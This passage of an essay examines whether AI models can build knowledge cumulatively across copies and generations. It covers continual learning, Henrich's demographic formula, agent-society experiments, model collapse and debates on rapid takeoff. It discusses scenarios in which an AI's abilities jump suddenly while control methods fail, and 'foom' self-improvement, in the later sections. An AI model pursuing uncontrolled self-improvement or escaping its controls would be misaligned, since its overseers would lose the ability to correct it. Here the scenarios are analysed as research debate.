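If one copy in a thousand meets a situation on a given day, a thousand copies have a 63% chance of seeing it that day, and a million copies will almost certainly see it, about a thousand times. If only one copy in a million meets it, the chance is 0.1% for a thousand copies and 63% for a million. The extra copies therefore help almost only with rare situations, which matter a great deal in medicine and aviation. But a million copies would meet the one-in-a-million case only about once a day, and networks learn poorly from one example, so they would need something like Synapse's practice material to benefit much from it.

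### Longer contexts and frequent releases

Nathan Lambert doubts that continual learning needs its own breakthrough. Transformer quotes him saying that developers only have to "keep scaling systems" to get something indistinguishable from human learning. *Prosaic Continual Learning* makes a similar case from experience with recent models, which have become better at using their notes and ignoring irrelevant ones. A person may need six months to become productive in a job, and a model might one day fit six months of records into its context.

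Patel replies that a context can't keep growing as a model learns from more and more users. He also thinks compressing experience into weights helps a learner find general rules, while keeping a perfect record of the details does not. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* similarly argues that models have superhuman memory in both their weights and their contexts, but nothing that moves information from one to the other. Lambert could well be right about a single agent in one office, where the records are limited. But combining what a million agents learn is much harder to do with text, for the same reasons that limit shared notes.

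Companies could instead pool successful sessions from deployed copies between releases and train the next model on them. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* considers how Anthropic might do this every month with its programming agent, and concludes that this might produce very powerful programming agents but would not be continual learning. In the *AI 2027* scenario, developers add a round of training every week and later every day, which would gradually remove the distinction between periodic training and continual learning. OpenAI and Anthropic both said in 2025 that they could train on consumers' conversations unless users opted out, so Patel's claim that developers currently throw away their most valuable data seems too strong. However, neither company has shown how much its models gain from this training.

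The Indian newspaper *Amar Ujala* counts 44 models released by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in 2026 up to 18 November, or nearly one a week, although many are smaller or cheaper versions of others. For a lesson that stays true and applies widely, such as how to use a common program, waiting a few months for the next release is a small drawback compared with having to train every new employee. But an agent that learns how a particular customer likes things done needs that lesson the next day, so it will have to write the lesson down until its weights can change overnight.

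## Whether shared learning accumulates across generations of models

Spreading a lesson to a million copies of a model, by any of the routes described so far, does not improve the lesson. Cumulative culture also requires later learners to surpass the best earlier ones, generation after generation. Anthropologists have a formula for when this happens in human groups, and it suggests that accurate copying is only half of what is required.

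### When a group gains or loses a skill

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, developed the formula to explain a loss of skills in Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds of more specialised tools. Excavations suggest that the Tasmanian toolkit had once been larger. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago.

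Henrich's explanation is that isolation shrank the pool of people who could learn from one another. In his formula, N learners all try to copy the most skilled person in the group. A hard skill is difficult to copy, so a typical learner falls short of that person by an amount α. Learners also differ from one another through luck, mistakes and experiments, and β measures how widely their attempts spread. A few may therefore surpass the person they copied, and the next generation copies the best of them. The average change in skill per generation is

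change = −α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

The number 0.577 comes from the lopsided distribution that Henrich assumed for the learners' attempts, in which a few are much better than most. The best of N attempts then lies, on average, β × (0.577 + ln N) above the most common result. If this gap is larger than α, the best learner in each generation beats the best in the last. If it is smaller, the skill declines, even though everybody copies the best person available.

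The table applies the formula to two made-up skills, both with β = 1.

| Number of learners | Change per generation, simple skill (α = 2) | Change per generation, hard skill (α = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | +0.2 | −1.8 |
| 20 | +1.6 | −0.4 |
| 31 | +2.0 | 0.0 |
| 1,000 | +5.5 | +3.5 |
| 1,000,000 | +12.4 | +10.4 |

The hard skill improves only in groups of about 31 or more learners. A group that shrank from 1,000 to 20 would keep improving the simple skill but lose the hard one. This fits Henrich's reading of the Tasmanian record, in which stone-working improved slightly while bone tools vanished. Each extra learner also adds less than the last, because the formula depends on the logarithm of the number of learners. Going from 1,000 learners to a million only triples the gain in the hard skill.

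As an illustration, we can apply the same formula to copies of an AI model, although nobody has measured α or β for them. Copying a file loses nothing, so α is zero. If a million copies varied as much as people do (β = 1), they would gain 14.4 per generation, about four times as much as 1,000 people learning the hard skill. But copies of one model start with the same weights and may all try much the same thing. If β were 0.1, the million copies would gain only 1.4, less than half as much as the 1,000 people, and if β were zero they would gain nothing. They would match the 1,000 people at a β of about 0.24.

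In practice β is not zero, because language models choose their words partly at random and different instances meet different problems. The formula also counts time in generations instead of years. If machines could complete a generation in a month and people needed 25 years, 300 machine generations would fit into one human generation, and even a small β might be enough for machines to outpace people. But the formula assumes that learners can tell who is best. Archers can see whose arrow flies farthest, but a program has no such simple test for choosing the best of a million research proposals.

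### Larger groups and partly separate ones

In 2013 Maxime Derex and his colleagues tested the idea by having groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 people play a computer game. The players first saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, and could later look at what other members of their group had made. Larger groups lost less of what they had learned, improved on it more often and were more likely to keep both skills.

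In a 2014 study, Michael Muthukrishna and his colleagues instead varied the number of teachers, letting each learner observe either one or five people from the previous "generation". Over ten generations, learners with five teachers became steadily better at using an image editor, while those with one did not improve. A second experiment started with people trained to tie difficult knots. Later generations lost some of this skill in both groups, but lost it faster with one teacher. In the last generation of both experiments, every learner with five teachers did better than every learner with one.

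More contact can also hold a group back. In 2016 Derex and Robert Boyd had groups of six play a game in which they developed a remedy by combining ingredients. In some groups everyone could see everyone else's results, while others were split into smaller subgroups with occasional contact between them. Members of the fully connected groups soon copied whoever was ahead, so each group followed a single line of development. The partly connected groups kept several lines going and later combined them, reaching complex remedies that no fully connected group found. The game was designed to reward such combinations, so the result does not show how often too much contact holds groups back.

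Copies of a model that average their gradients after every step are as fully connected as learners can be. The subgroups in this experiment are more like models that specialise separately and are then distilled into a single student. The fastest way for machines to share existing knowledge may therefore not be the best way for them to discover something new.

These experiments don't settle what happened in prehistory. Leiden University's *Population size fails to explain the evolution of complex culture* (2016) summarises a review by Krist Vaesen and three colleagues, who found no data showing that population size directly affects how fast a society's technology develops. They also argue that the Tasmanian record contradicts the theories it inspired. In *The empirical case against the ‘demographic turn’ in Palaeolithic archaeology*, Collard, Vaesen and colleagues (2016) argue similarly against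 explaining the major changes of the Old Stone Age by population size. Henrich reports a dispute over one of his own examples. He takes the disappearance of fish bones from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago as a sign that people stopped fishing, but one archaeologist thinks the earlier bones may have come from the stomachs of butchered seals.

Henrich's N is the number of people who learn from one another, which archaeologists can't count. A weak link between population and technology therefore doesn't refute the formula, but prehistory offers little support for it either. Engineers who work with AI agents know how many there are and which can access one another's work, so they can test the idea much more directly.

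### Generations and societies of AI agents

A fair test of accumulation compares a group or chain of learners with a single learner that gets the same total practice or computing. Otherwise the group may do better simply because it makes more attempts.

Jonathan Cook and his colleagues ran such a test in 2024 with small networks trained by reinforcement learning. One task was to visit coloured goals on a grid in the right order, which the agents had to discover. Agents in each new generation could watch one from the previous generation and could also explore. When training balanced watching and exploring, later generations surpassed earlier ones. They also did better than agents that had the same total experience in a single lifetime. This is real accumulation on a small scale, though each task, like the pigeons' route home, had a best solution, which the researchers had fixed in advance.

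Several short lives can be better than one long one, possibly because a network trained for a long time has trouble changing its behaviour, as seems to have happened with the older network in OpenAI's Dota 2 project. But in Liu's text games, chains of agents that passed on notes did worse than a single agent with the same number of lives. Liu's and Cook's results may differ largely because of how much each generation could learn from the last. Liu's agents could pass on only 300 characters, whereas Cook's could watch a skilled agent at work.

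*The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (Zhuang, 2025) describes a group of language models that learn from one another. The system, POLIS, used small models from different developers, with one to four billion weights each. In each round, the models separately solved newly generated mathematics problems and checked one another's solutions. A solution was kept only if every other model approved it. The models then ranked the remaining solutions for qualities such as clarity, stored the best in a shared memory and trained on them. The problems became harder or easier depending on how well the group was doing.

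The table gives average scores on four tests of mathematics and science. The middle column shows the best of six methods that train a model without such a group.

| Model | Before training | Best method without a group | After POLIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BitCPM4-1B | 31.6% | 44.5% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.0% | 49.4% | 55.9% |
| Phi-4-mini | 45.5% | 51.9% | 55.3% |
| Gemma3-4B | 51.8% | 55.6% | 60.6% |

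POLIS scored 8.8 to 18.9 points higher than the untrained models, but methods without a group achieved most of that improvement. POLIS scored 2.9 to 6.5 points higher than the best other method. Zhuang does not report whether the methods used equal computing, and POLIS probably used more because several models had to check every solution, so this advantage could come from cooperation, extra computing or both. Some of the gains are also small in absolute terms. The smallest model's score on AIME 2024 rose by 63%, but only from 3.0% to 4.9%, about half a problem on a test of 30.

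The four models averaged 41.5% before they started and 54.8% with the full system. They averaged 49.6% without the shared memory, 45.5% without training on the solutions, and 37.8% without the peer checks. Removing the checks lowered the average most, and left the group worse than when it began even though the models still shared their work. Groups of mixed models also improved faster than groups of models of similar size and reached a higher level, as Henrich's formula would predict if mixing them increases β.

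*TerraLingua* (2026) describes a world with no set task, in which agents look for food, reproduce and die after at most 100 turns. They can leave written notes, such as food maps or rules for sharing energy, which others can read and rewrite after the author's death. A separate language model read the records and identified which notes had drawn on which earlier ones. Across five runs of the standard version, the longest line of descent averaged 175 notes. One such line began with greetings and offers of help and led to a formal scheme for sharing energy.

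In a control version, agents could write notes but never see them, and the lines of descent stayed short. This was partly inevitable, since agents can't build on notes they can't see. Agents with readable notes cooperated more and were less aggressive, but their populations survived for an average of only 1,671 turns, compared with 2,251 in the control version, perhaps because reading the notes gave the agents more to think about. The notes clearly accumulated, but survival times gave no evidence that they contained useful knowledge. A language model again judged novelty, and it rated only about 0.2% of notes in the standard version as highly novel.

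*GLOSSOGEN* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander et al., 2026) tested whether newcomers can learn something other agents invented. Two agents had to treat an imaginary alien. One could see the symptoms and act on them, and the other had the treatment instructions. Every character they sent used a second, and in the strictest version they had 150 seconds a round. Between some rounds, they could discuss how to do better. Under this time pressure, the stronger models invented codes. One pair using GPT-5.4 shortened a 29-word instruction to "@L12gA".

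After 14 rounds, the researchers had a newcomer replace the agent that treated the alien. The newcomer could see up to ten earlier rounds, but not the discussions in which the original pair had agreed on the code. Each extra round it saw raised its team's success rate by about 1.7 percentage points on average. Newcomers also asked what particular symbols meant. The outcome depended heavily on the code. With one of GPT-5.4's codes, the success rate rose from 84.8% for the original pair to 97.0% for the new team. With one of Claude Opus 4.7's codes, it fell from 93.9% to 54.5%.

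Llama 3.3 70B, an older and weaker model, never invented a code and always failed under the strict limit when paired with itself. But it partly learned some of the codes that Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented, so a few strong agents could supply inventions to many weaker ones. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues conclude that current language models have the ingredients for cumulative culture. Their experiment shows that an invention can outlast its inventor, but it had only one handover, so it doesn't show whether successors would keep improving the invention.

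Of these experiments, only Cook's shows a chain of learners beating a single learner with equal experience, and it used small networks in simple worlds. Among the experiments with language models, POLIS comes closest to showing this, but it doesn't include a comparison at equal compute, which would settle the question.

### Model collapse

A line of models in which each learns from the last one's outputs can get worse, a problem called model collapse that Ilia Shumailov and his colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024. The POLIS group that stopped checking its work also got worse.

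When each model learns from the previous one's writing, much of the decline in quality comes from sampling. Suppose one sentence in a thousand uses some rare construction, and a model writes 1,000 sentences to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the construction. A successor that learns only from those sentences will never use it, and neither will any later model in the line. Common constructions are almost certain to appear, so the rare ones disappear first. Each model also makes mistakes, which its successor learns as if they were facts.

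Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly trained a small language model (125 million weights) on text the previous version had written. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval buildings by listing jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random tenth of the original human text in the training data, the models declined much less.

Later that year, Matthias Gerstgrasser and his colleagues showed why keeping the earlier data makes such a difference. A simplified version of their argument uses models that estimate a single number. The first model averages a batch of real measurements, and its estimate has a random error with variance s². It then produces a new batch of data around its estimate, and the average of that batch differs from the estimate by another random error with the same variance.

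If each batch replaces the last, all these errors add up. After n generations the variance is n × s². If every batch is kept, the nth batch is only one among n. Its error moves the estimate by only 1/n as much, which adds s²/n² to the variance. The total is

s² × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

If the batches accumulate, the variance never exceeds 1.65 × s². After 100 generations it is 1.63 × s², compared with 100 × s² if each batch replaces the last. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a similar limit for linear regression and found the same pattern in small language models trained on children's stories and in programs that generate images and molecules.

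Keeping the data prevents collapse, but it does not make knowledge accumulate across generations. In the example, all the models' information about the number comes from the first batch of measurements, and the hundredth model's estimate is slightly worse than the first model's. Later models can improve on the first only if they get more measurements or another way to tell good estimates from bad ones.

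In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) compare model collapse to the way a language changes as each generation learns it from a limited sample of the previous generation's speech. They followed two models with seven billion parameters each, LLaMA-2 and Mistral, through ten generations. In every generation, the current model wrote 50,000 passages, which the researchers used to fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model. Only the text passed from one generation to the next, so any decline had to come from the data.

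The changes in LLaMA-2 were similar to some that linguists have observed in human language. By the third generation, regular forms of rare verbs were replacing irregular ones, such as "wringed" for "wrung", while the common form "went" mostly survived. The rarest quarter of sentence patterns kept 32% of its original variety, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. Patterns that depend on context and the speaker's purpose, such as rhetorical questions, lasted 4.2 generations on average, while basic grammatical patterns lasted 8.7.

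Guo and colleagues also measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar forms. This consistency rose from 0.41 to 0.47 over three generations, then fell to 0.31 in the tenth, which suggests that the models did not simply get worse with every generation. Learners tend to simplify, which at first makes a language more orderly but eventually leaves it unable to express much. In experiments with people, artificial languages stay both orderly and expressive if learners also have to use them to communicate.

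To imitate that requirement, Guo and colleagues had a larger model score how well each passage conveyed its content, and kept the best 70%. After ten generations, consistency was 0.48, higher than at the start. When they kept a random 70% instead, consistency fell to 0.33, so the improvement came from the scoring. But even with scoring, consistency peaked at 0.51 in the fifth generation and then slipped, and the scoring was done by a more capable model from outside the chain. In this experiment, selection held off decline and perhaps produced a small gain, but consistency did not keep rising.

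Commercial developers rarely work under the conditions that cause the worst collapse, because they can keep their human-written text, collect more of it and discard bad outputs. The smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 improved instead of collapsing. This suggests that collapse results from copying without selection rather than from a fixed limit on what models can learn from one another. The gradual loss of rare material could still be a problem, because tests of average performance may not reveal it.

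### How alike the models are

Henrich's formula and the experiments on groups both suggest that a ratchet needs variety. *Artificial Hivemind*, a 2025 study by Liwei Jiang and her colleagues, found little of it among language models. They collected about 26,000 requests from real users that had no single right answer, and compared how different models replied. In one example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, with settings that allowed considerable randomness. Nearly all of the 1,250 replies fell into two groups, a larger one that compared time to a river and a smaller one that compared it to a weaver.

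Models from different companies may be alike because they train on much of the same internet text, learn from similar human ratings and sometimes train on one another's outputs. The study can't show how much each contributes. It measured replies to short requests, so it doesn't show that models would be as similar in how they carried out a month of research.

Language models also make similar errors. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in 2025. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random from three wrong answers. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

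This weakens peer checking, which was so important in POLIS. Suppose each of three checkers approves a wrong solution 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three approve it in only 0.8% of cases. If they always make the same mistakes, all three approve it in 20% of cases, and the second and third checkers add nothing. If the group then trains on the solutions it approved, its shared mistakes become harder to detect in the next round.

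People who use the same models may also become more alike. In 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked people to write very short stories, some with ideas from a language model. Readers rated the assisted stories better on average, but those stories were also more similar to one another than the unassisted ones were.

Some evidence suggests that models can differ more when they have separate histories. In the experiments with the imaginary alien, different pairs of agents invented different codes, even when all ran on the same model. Each pair built on its own early choices, so the pairs diverged further over time. *TerraLingua* cites earlier work in which groups of language models innovated most when they were only partly connected, as in Derex and Boyd's experiment with people. A developer could therefore get more variety from identical copies by letting them work apart for longer before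 they share, though good ideas would then spread more slowly.

### Tools that transmit or societies that innovate

The psychologist Alison Gopnik has argued that such models only pass on what people have already found, rather than adding to it. In a 2025 article in *Science*, she and Henry Farrell, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans described large AI models as cultural and social technologies, comparable to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. All of these help people use what other people know, as a library can make a discovery much easier without making the discovery itself.

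Gopnik and two colleagues tested a related idea in 2023. They asked children, adults and language models which object would help somebody draw a circle without a compass. People often mention rulers along with compasses, but a teapot with a round bottom would work better. Children and adults usually chose the teapot, while the language models did less well. Those models are long out of date, but the argument behind the test doesn't depend on one result. A system that learns which words go together will do best where people have already written about the answer.

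Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* that progress depends increasingly on generating new data, which learning by imitation can't do because the behaviour it copies must already be in the data. They imagine a program trained on everything people knew before the double-slit experiment, which helped lead to quantum physics. Nothing in the program's data would let it predict the experiment's outcome.

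But no physicist could have worked out the double-slit result from a library either, because somebody had to do the experiment. The example shows that learners need contact with something outside their training data, which an AI agent can also have if it can run programs or direct a laboratory. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues accept this and look for ways groups of agents could keep creating new problems for one another.

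Self-play, which AlphaGo Zero used, is one way to keep generating novelty, because the program always has an opponent at its own level. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues think it eventually stops producing novelty in games where one player's gain is the other's loss. As the players improve, the strategies worth using shrink to a small set that beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. The researchers expect more from larger groups that both compete and cooperate, but wrote in 2024 that no existing system of this kind kept building new inventions on old ones.

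In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new kinds of social organisation, such as language, writing and law, rather than from better individual brains. For example, a Sumerian scribe who recorded grain did not need to understand the economy that his records made possible. They expect the next leap to come in the same way, from billions of people working with an even larger number of AI agents, which can split into copies, divide up a problem and combine their results.

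Their main evidence from AI is a study of reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. Training had rewarded these models only for accurate answers, yet their written reasoning came to resemble an argument among several people with different views. Strengthening this pattern improved the models' accuracy. This supports the value of disagreement, but a single model produced every side of each argument, so the result doesn't show that a society of separate agents would do better than one model with the same amount of computing. The rest of the essay relies mainly on history.

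James Evans is an author of both this essay and the *Science* article, and the two views are less opposed than they seem. Writing is also a tool that transmits knowledge, and it helped human societies produce much that no individual could have. A model that never had an original idea could still speed up accumulation by combining people's ideas. It is harder to say whether a group of models could keep building on earlier knowledge without people supplying the new ideas or choosing the good ones.

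Shared learning already seems to accumulate to some extent when a program can check the results. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, published in 2025, uses language models to change existing programs, then runs and scores the new versions. It keeps good and varied programs as starting points for later changes. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, when the best comparable method, from 1969, needed 49. The stored programs carried improvements forward, so the language models' weights did not have to change. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule.

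A model can also write its own problems. In 2025 Andrew Zhao and his colleagues trained one to invent and solve programming puzzles, while an ordinary program ran the code to check the answers. The model, which had already learned from a vast amount of human text, improved at both programming and mathematics without any problems written by people. The checks kept it from learning its own mistakes, which happens when a line of models collapses.

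There is some doubt about how much such training adds. Also in 2025, Yang Yue and his colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on checkable problems. The trained models did better when given one attempt, but the original models solved as many problems or more when given many attempts. This suggests that the training mostly made the models more reliable at finding solutions they could already reach. Even so, a solution that turns up once in a thousand attempts is new knowledge if nobody had found it before and a checker can recognise it. The mathematical results of 2026 are also hard to explain as only the transmission of existing knowledge.

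The dispute is therefore mostly about work that no program can score. A group of models can generate many medical theories, but agreement among them is weak evidence if they share the same blind spots. A new drug has to be tested in a clinical trial, and using a million copies of a model to propose treatments doesn't remove the wait for patients' results.

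## What human prehistory suggests about AI

Experiments on groups of AI agents are recent and short, so some forecasters look to our own species, the one case in which shared learning has run for thousands of generations. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees roughly six or seven million years ago, which is not long in evolutionary terms. There are now about eight billion people and perhaps 100,000 to 300,000 chimpanzees. These forecasters argue that if fairly small changes to an ape had such large effects, a fairly small improvement to an AI system might too.

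How much human prehistory tells us about AI depends on what caused the jump in human capabilities. If it was individual brainpower, somewhat larger or better models might suddenly become far more capable. If it was culture, the change was in how much of each individual's learning survived, and the question for AI is whether developers already keep what their models learn. Franklin's men starved where the Netsilik had lived for centuries, which is good evidence for culture. But brains and culture probably grew together. Michael Muthukrishna, Joseph Henrich and two colleagues simulated populations whose members could learn alone or from others, and in which larger brains held more knowledge but needed more energy. In the right environment, learning from others made larger brains worth the extra energy, and larger brains left more knowledge for others to learn. The human brain is about three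 times the size of a chimpanzee's, so culture may not have caused the jump alone.

### Learning that no longer died with the learner

The AI researcher Quintin Pope accepts the cultural explanation but concludes that AI is not due for a similar jump. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) argues against the prediction that an AI system's abilities will suddenly jump in many fields at once while the methods for controlling it fail. People who expect this often compare AI training to evolution, which produced brains that learn far faster than genes change.

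Pope attributes the human jump to culture, which preserves some of what people learn. Animals learn all their lives, but nearly all of that learning disappears when they die. Only their genes reach the next generation, and natural selection changes those slightly. Pope assumes that a brain makes two small adjustments a second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation. If culture preserves one part in 10,000 of what people learn, each generation passes on the equivalent of more than 100,000 adjustments, against one round of natural selection. By this estimate, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes.

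This estimate assumes that one adjustment in a brain is worth about as much as one round of selection, which nobody has measured. But even if culture kept only one part in a million of what brains learn, it would still be over 1,000 times faster than selection.

A critic who replied to Pope asked why no other species had made more use of imitation, parental teaching and other ways of passing on learning, which existed long before humans, if the gains were so large. The critic suggested that humans may have needed something else first, such as symbolic language or a few particular ideas. If the trigger was that specific, AI developers could stumble on one too. A defender of Pope's view answered that none of these ways of passing on learning could carry general knowledge about the world without language. That may be right, but the explanation then depends on the invention of language rather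 than on how much learning animals failed to pass on, and the invention of language is much harder to compare with anything in AI.

Pope's claim about AI is easier to check. Developers put most of their computing into a single large model rather than training billions of small ones and deleting each before training the next. The large model's training text already contains much of human culture. Each new model usually starts from random weights, but reusing the computing from older models would add little if each model uses far more than the last. If every model uses ten times as much computing as the one before, all the earlier models together used only 11% as much as the newest. If each uses twice as much, perfect reuse would at most double the effective total. OpenAI's Dota 2 project suggests that even these figures may overstate the loss from starting afresh, because the network with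 inherited weights was weaker than one trained from scratch.

*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn: Optimization Slack* summarizes Pope's view that current training is something like one continuous lifetime. That description fits the data and methods, which developers keep, better than it fits deployed models. An instance with fixed weights can work all day and lose what it learned when its session ends, much as an animal does when it dies. If AI has untapped potential like that released by human culture, it most likely lies in this lost learning.

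But the reserve seems far smaller. By the earlier estimate, training once on all the text that deployed models process would take roughly as much computing as a developer now uses in total. The learning that developers forgo is therefore about as large as the learning they already do, rather than 100,000 times larger. Computing is a crude measure of experience, and some of what deployed copies encounter is surely more useful than another trillion tokens from the internet, but the comparison still mostly supports Pope's view.

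Pope still thinks AI could advance very fast, either because AI systems contribute to AI research or because they gather their own training data, for instance by running rapid cycles of biological experiments. But he expects these to produce a smaller jump than culture did for humans. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that both routes resemble the mechanism that Pope credits for the human jump. Pope agrees that there is a vague resemblance, because in each case the products of one generation improve the training of the next. They mainly disagree about how large the effect would be, which we can't estimate from the human case.

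### A better channel than speech

A separate debate concerns "foom", the idea that an AI system could go from one person's ability to that of a whole civilisation within days or hours. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky did much to popularise it, and his reasons have little to do with culture. He argues that general intelligence appeared much later than neurons, so evolution has had little time to refine it. He also argues that a good enough learner can do without inherited knowledge, citing AlphaZero, a game-playing program that surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself.

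The engineer Jacob Cannell considers foom, or very rapid AI self-improvement, possible but unlikely. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), he points out that AlphaZero used 5,000 specialised chips and played far more games than any human expert could. He adds that Go, unlike the real world, is simple enough for a small network to predict perfectly.

Cannell does think something like foom has happened once, and that "it was us". He describes human brains as ordinary primate brains, slightly larger and trained for longer, that language connected into families, tribes and civilisations. In his view that transition can happen only once, and AI systems trained on human text are already past it. He still expects enormous changes, because AI systems can run faster than people and need not die.

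Much of Cannell's case against foom rests on the claim that the brain is close to the best design its materials allow. One reader objected that the same reasoning, applied to a chimpanzee's brain, would seem to rule out humans. Cannell can answer that culture made the difference, but his argument then depends heavily on such a transition happening only once.

Other readers doubted that. One replied that people share only part of what they know, so much intuition and skill is lost whenever a great scientist, engineer or manager dies. On this view, speech was barely good enough for humans to start accumulating knowledge quickly, because if a worse form of communication had been enough, our ancestors would have done so earlier. The reader also argued that copying minds would share much more than speech does, and merging them would share even more. *How Smart Are Humans?* makes a similar argument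 and adds that, without the limits of biology, improving on language should not be hard in principle. Cannell's own conclusion is nearly the opposite.

The "barely good enough" argument assumes that humans began to advance rapidly soon after they became able to. Yet *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, while farming began about 12,000 years ago and writing about 6,000. People lived without farms for 96% of that time, so the timing may have depended more on population, climate or the slow growth of knowledge than on how well people could talk. Ways of passing on knowledge have also improved since then. According to a reply in defence of Cannell, much skill still dies with its owner, but by the time advanced AI arrives, writing, printing and the internet will have preserved much of the most important knowledge.

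We can roughly estimate how much time copying a trained expert would save. Suppose an expert learns until the age of 30 and works until 65. A copy would skip the 30 years of learning, so the same number of years of life would yield a little under twice as much expert work. That gain is valuable but hardly comparable to the origin of our species. The gain would be bigger if the copy could keep learning after 65 and build on a whole career. That would require continual learning as well as file copying, and deployed models are still worse than people at continual learning.

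Merging is further from what these readers imagine, because current methods either weaken skills that only one expert has or need another round of training. Readers also suggested changes no human could make, such as adding capacity to a nearly full brain or rewiring part of the visual system for mathematics. In the closest experiments so far, language models edited weights but mostly repaired faults.

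### Whether machines need the human path

Commenting on an essay that applied Muthukrishna and Henrich's model to AI, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah questioned whether the way humans came to accumulate knowledge tells us much about AI. He argued that humans in the model depend on social learning because brains can't grow without limit and people die. An AI system doesn't have to die, and its cost rises only in proportion to its size. On those assumptions, it would be better to build a system that learns well by itself.

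Shah later clarified that he was responding to that particular model. In practice, he expects AI systems to learn socially because this lets them use what people have already worked out. Others argue more broadly that, whatever caused humanity's takeoff, AI may not face the same obstacles, since humans age, sleep and cannot run several copies of themselves.

Language models began by imitating an enormous written culture and only later got much practice of their own, whereas animals learned alone for a very long time before one species came to rely on culture. This difference in order weakens any argument that expects AI to repeat the human sequence.

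Shah's two assumptions are less secure than his conclusion. For a fixed amount of data, the computing needed for training does rise in proportion to a model's size. But developers often increase the data in proportion too, and then a model ten times as large needs about 100 times as much computing. It is also unclear whether one long life can replace many short ones, since Liu's and Cook's experiments gave opposite answers. Cook's experiments suggest that starting afresh can help even a learner that does not have to die.

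### A million instances and their successor

Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, thinks language models lack something that human generations have. In a 2026 episode of the podcast *Doom Debates*, *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff*, he says these models will never match the human brain in some respects, and that they struggle more the further a task is from anything people have written about. He expects a different, more brain-like AI to overtake them.

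A reader of the interview asked whether that matters for long-term progress. The reader argued that humanity advanced over millennia because each generation gave the next a better start, not because each person went on learning. The reader imagined a million instances of a future model, "Opus 9", each gathering a week of experience, which the developer uses to train Opus 10 a month later, and asked whether this would have the same effect as a human generation passing on what it learned.

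The schedule is at least feasible. If each instance processed a million tokens a day, together they would process seven trillion in a week. Training on all of those tokens would take about 24 days, with 17 million tokens per step and five seconds per step. At the chip speed assumed earlier, this would require roughly 50,000 chips for a model with a trillion weights.

Byrnes doubts that the result would be a better model. He first dismisses training on everything the instances write, and the mathematics of training supports him. If p(x) is the probability that a model gives to a text x, the average gradient from training it on its own random outputs is

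Σₓ p(x) ∇ ln p(x) = Σₓ ∇p(x) = ∇(1) = 0

The probabilities always add up to 1, so the changes cancel out and the model stays the same on average. Sampling at a lower temperature is worse because the model becomes more certain without learning anything. If a model gives two words probabilities of 60% and 40%, and each successor perfectly imitates text sampled from its predecessor at a temperature of 0.5, the first word's share rises to 69%, 84%, 96% and then 99.8%.

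A developer could instead let the instances think for a while and train the successor only on their conclusions. Byrnes grants that this might work a little. But he expects that some conclusions would be wrong and that training would lock them in, leading the successor to make more mistakes, until the models get "dumber and dumber, not smarter and smarter". He points out that mathematicians invented their subject without proof assistants, programs that check proofs step by step.

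Another reader replied that AI instances doing real work would also run experiments, collect new data and have people review the results. This reader would not train on raw reasoning either, just as no one would teach a child from the laboratory notebooks of a million graduate students. Scientists condense their notebooks into papers, which are then condensed into textbooks. Liu's games suggest keeping the raw reasoning too, because early summaries left out observations that made sense only later.

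Whether mistakes accumulate depends on how fast later work corrects them. Suppose each round of training spoils 2% of a model's right answers, and checks fix 18% of its wrong ones. The share of wrong answers then settles at 10%. If the checks fix only 2%, it settles at 50%. Byrnes in effect predicts a low rate of correction, because a model that is confident in a mistake is unlikely to look for it. Different language models make similar errors, so this worry is reasonable for work that only other models check. But an experiment or a customer's complaint can reveal a mistake that every model shares, and a million working instances would encounter many experiments and complaints.

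Each human generation also has to relearn what the last one knew, which is slow but can expose errors. Students who work through a proof for themselves sometimes find a gap in it. A model trained to predict the proof's text does not have to check for gaps, and a copy of a model has the original's mistakes as well as its skills. Developers could have instances rederive or retest each result before adding it to the training data, but this would use up some of the time that copying saves.

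## From shared skills to the pace of capability growth

To judge whether machines could accumulate knowledge faster than humans do, we need to know how fast human knowledge grows, and that depends heavily on what we count.

### How fast human knowledge grows

Publications are the easiest thing to count. In 2021 Lutz Bornmann and his colleagues estimated that the scientific literature has grown by about 4% a year since the seventeenth century, doubling roughly every 17 years. But papers differ greatly in how much they add. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) compares papers on arXiv, a free online archive, from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Output per author has risen, mostly because teams have grown. The papers don't seem to contain more figures, tables or theorems than before, and the fastest growth has been in AI. *Anthropic's filing puts self-building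 AI at the threshold* (Linford, 2026) reports that arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month after monthly submissions passed 40,000.

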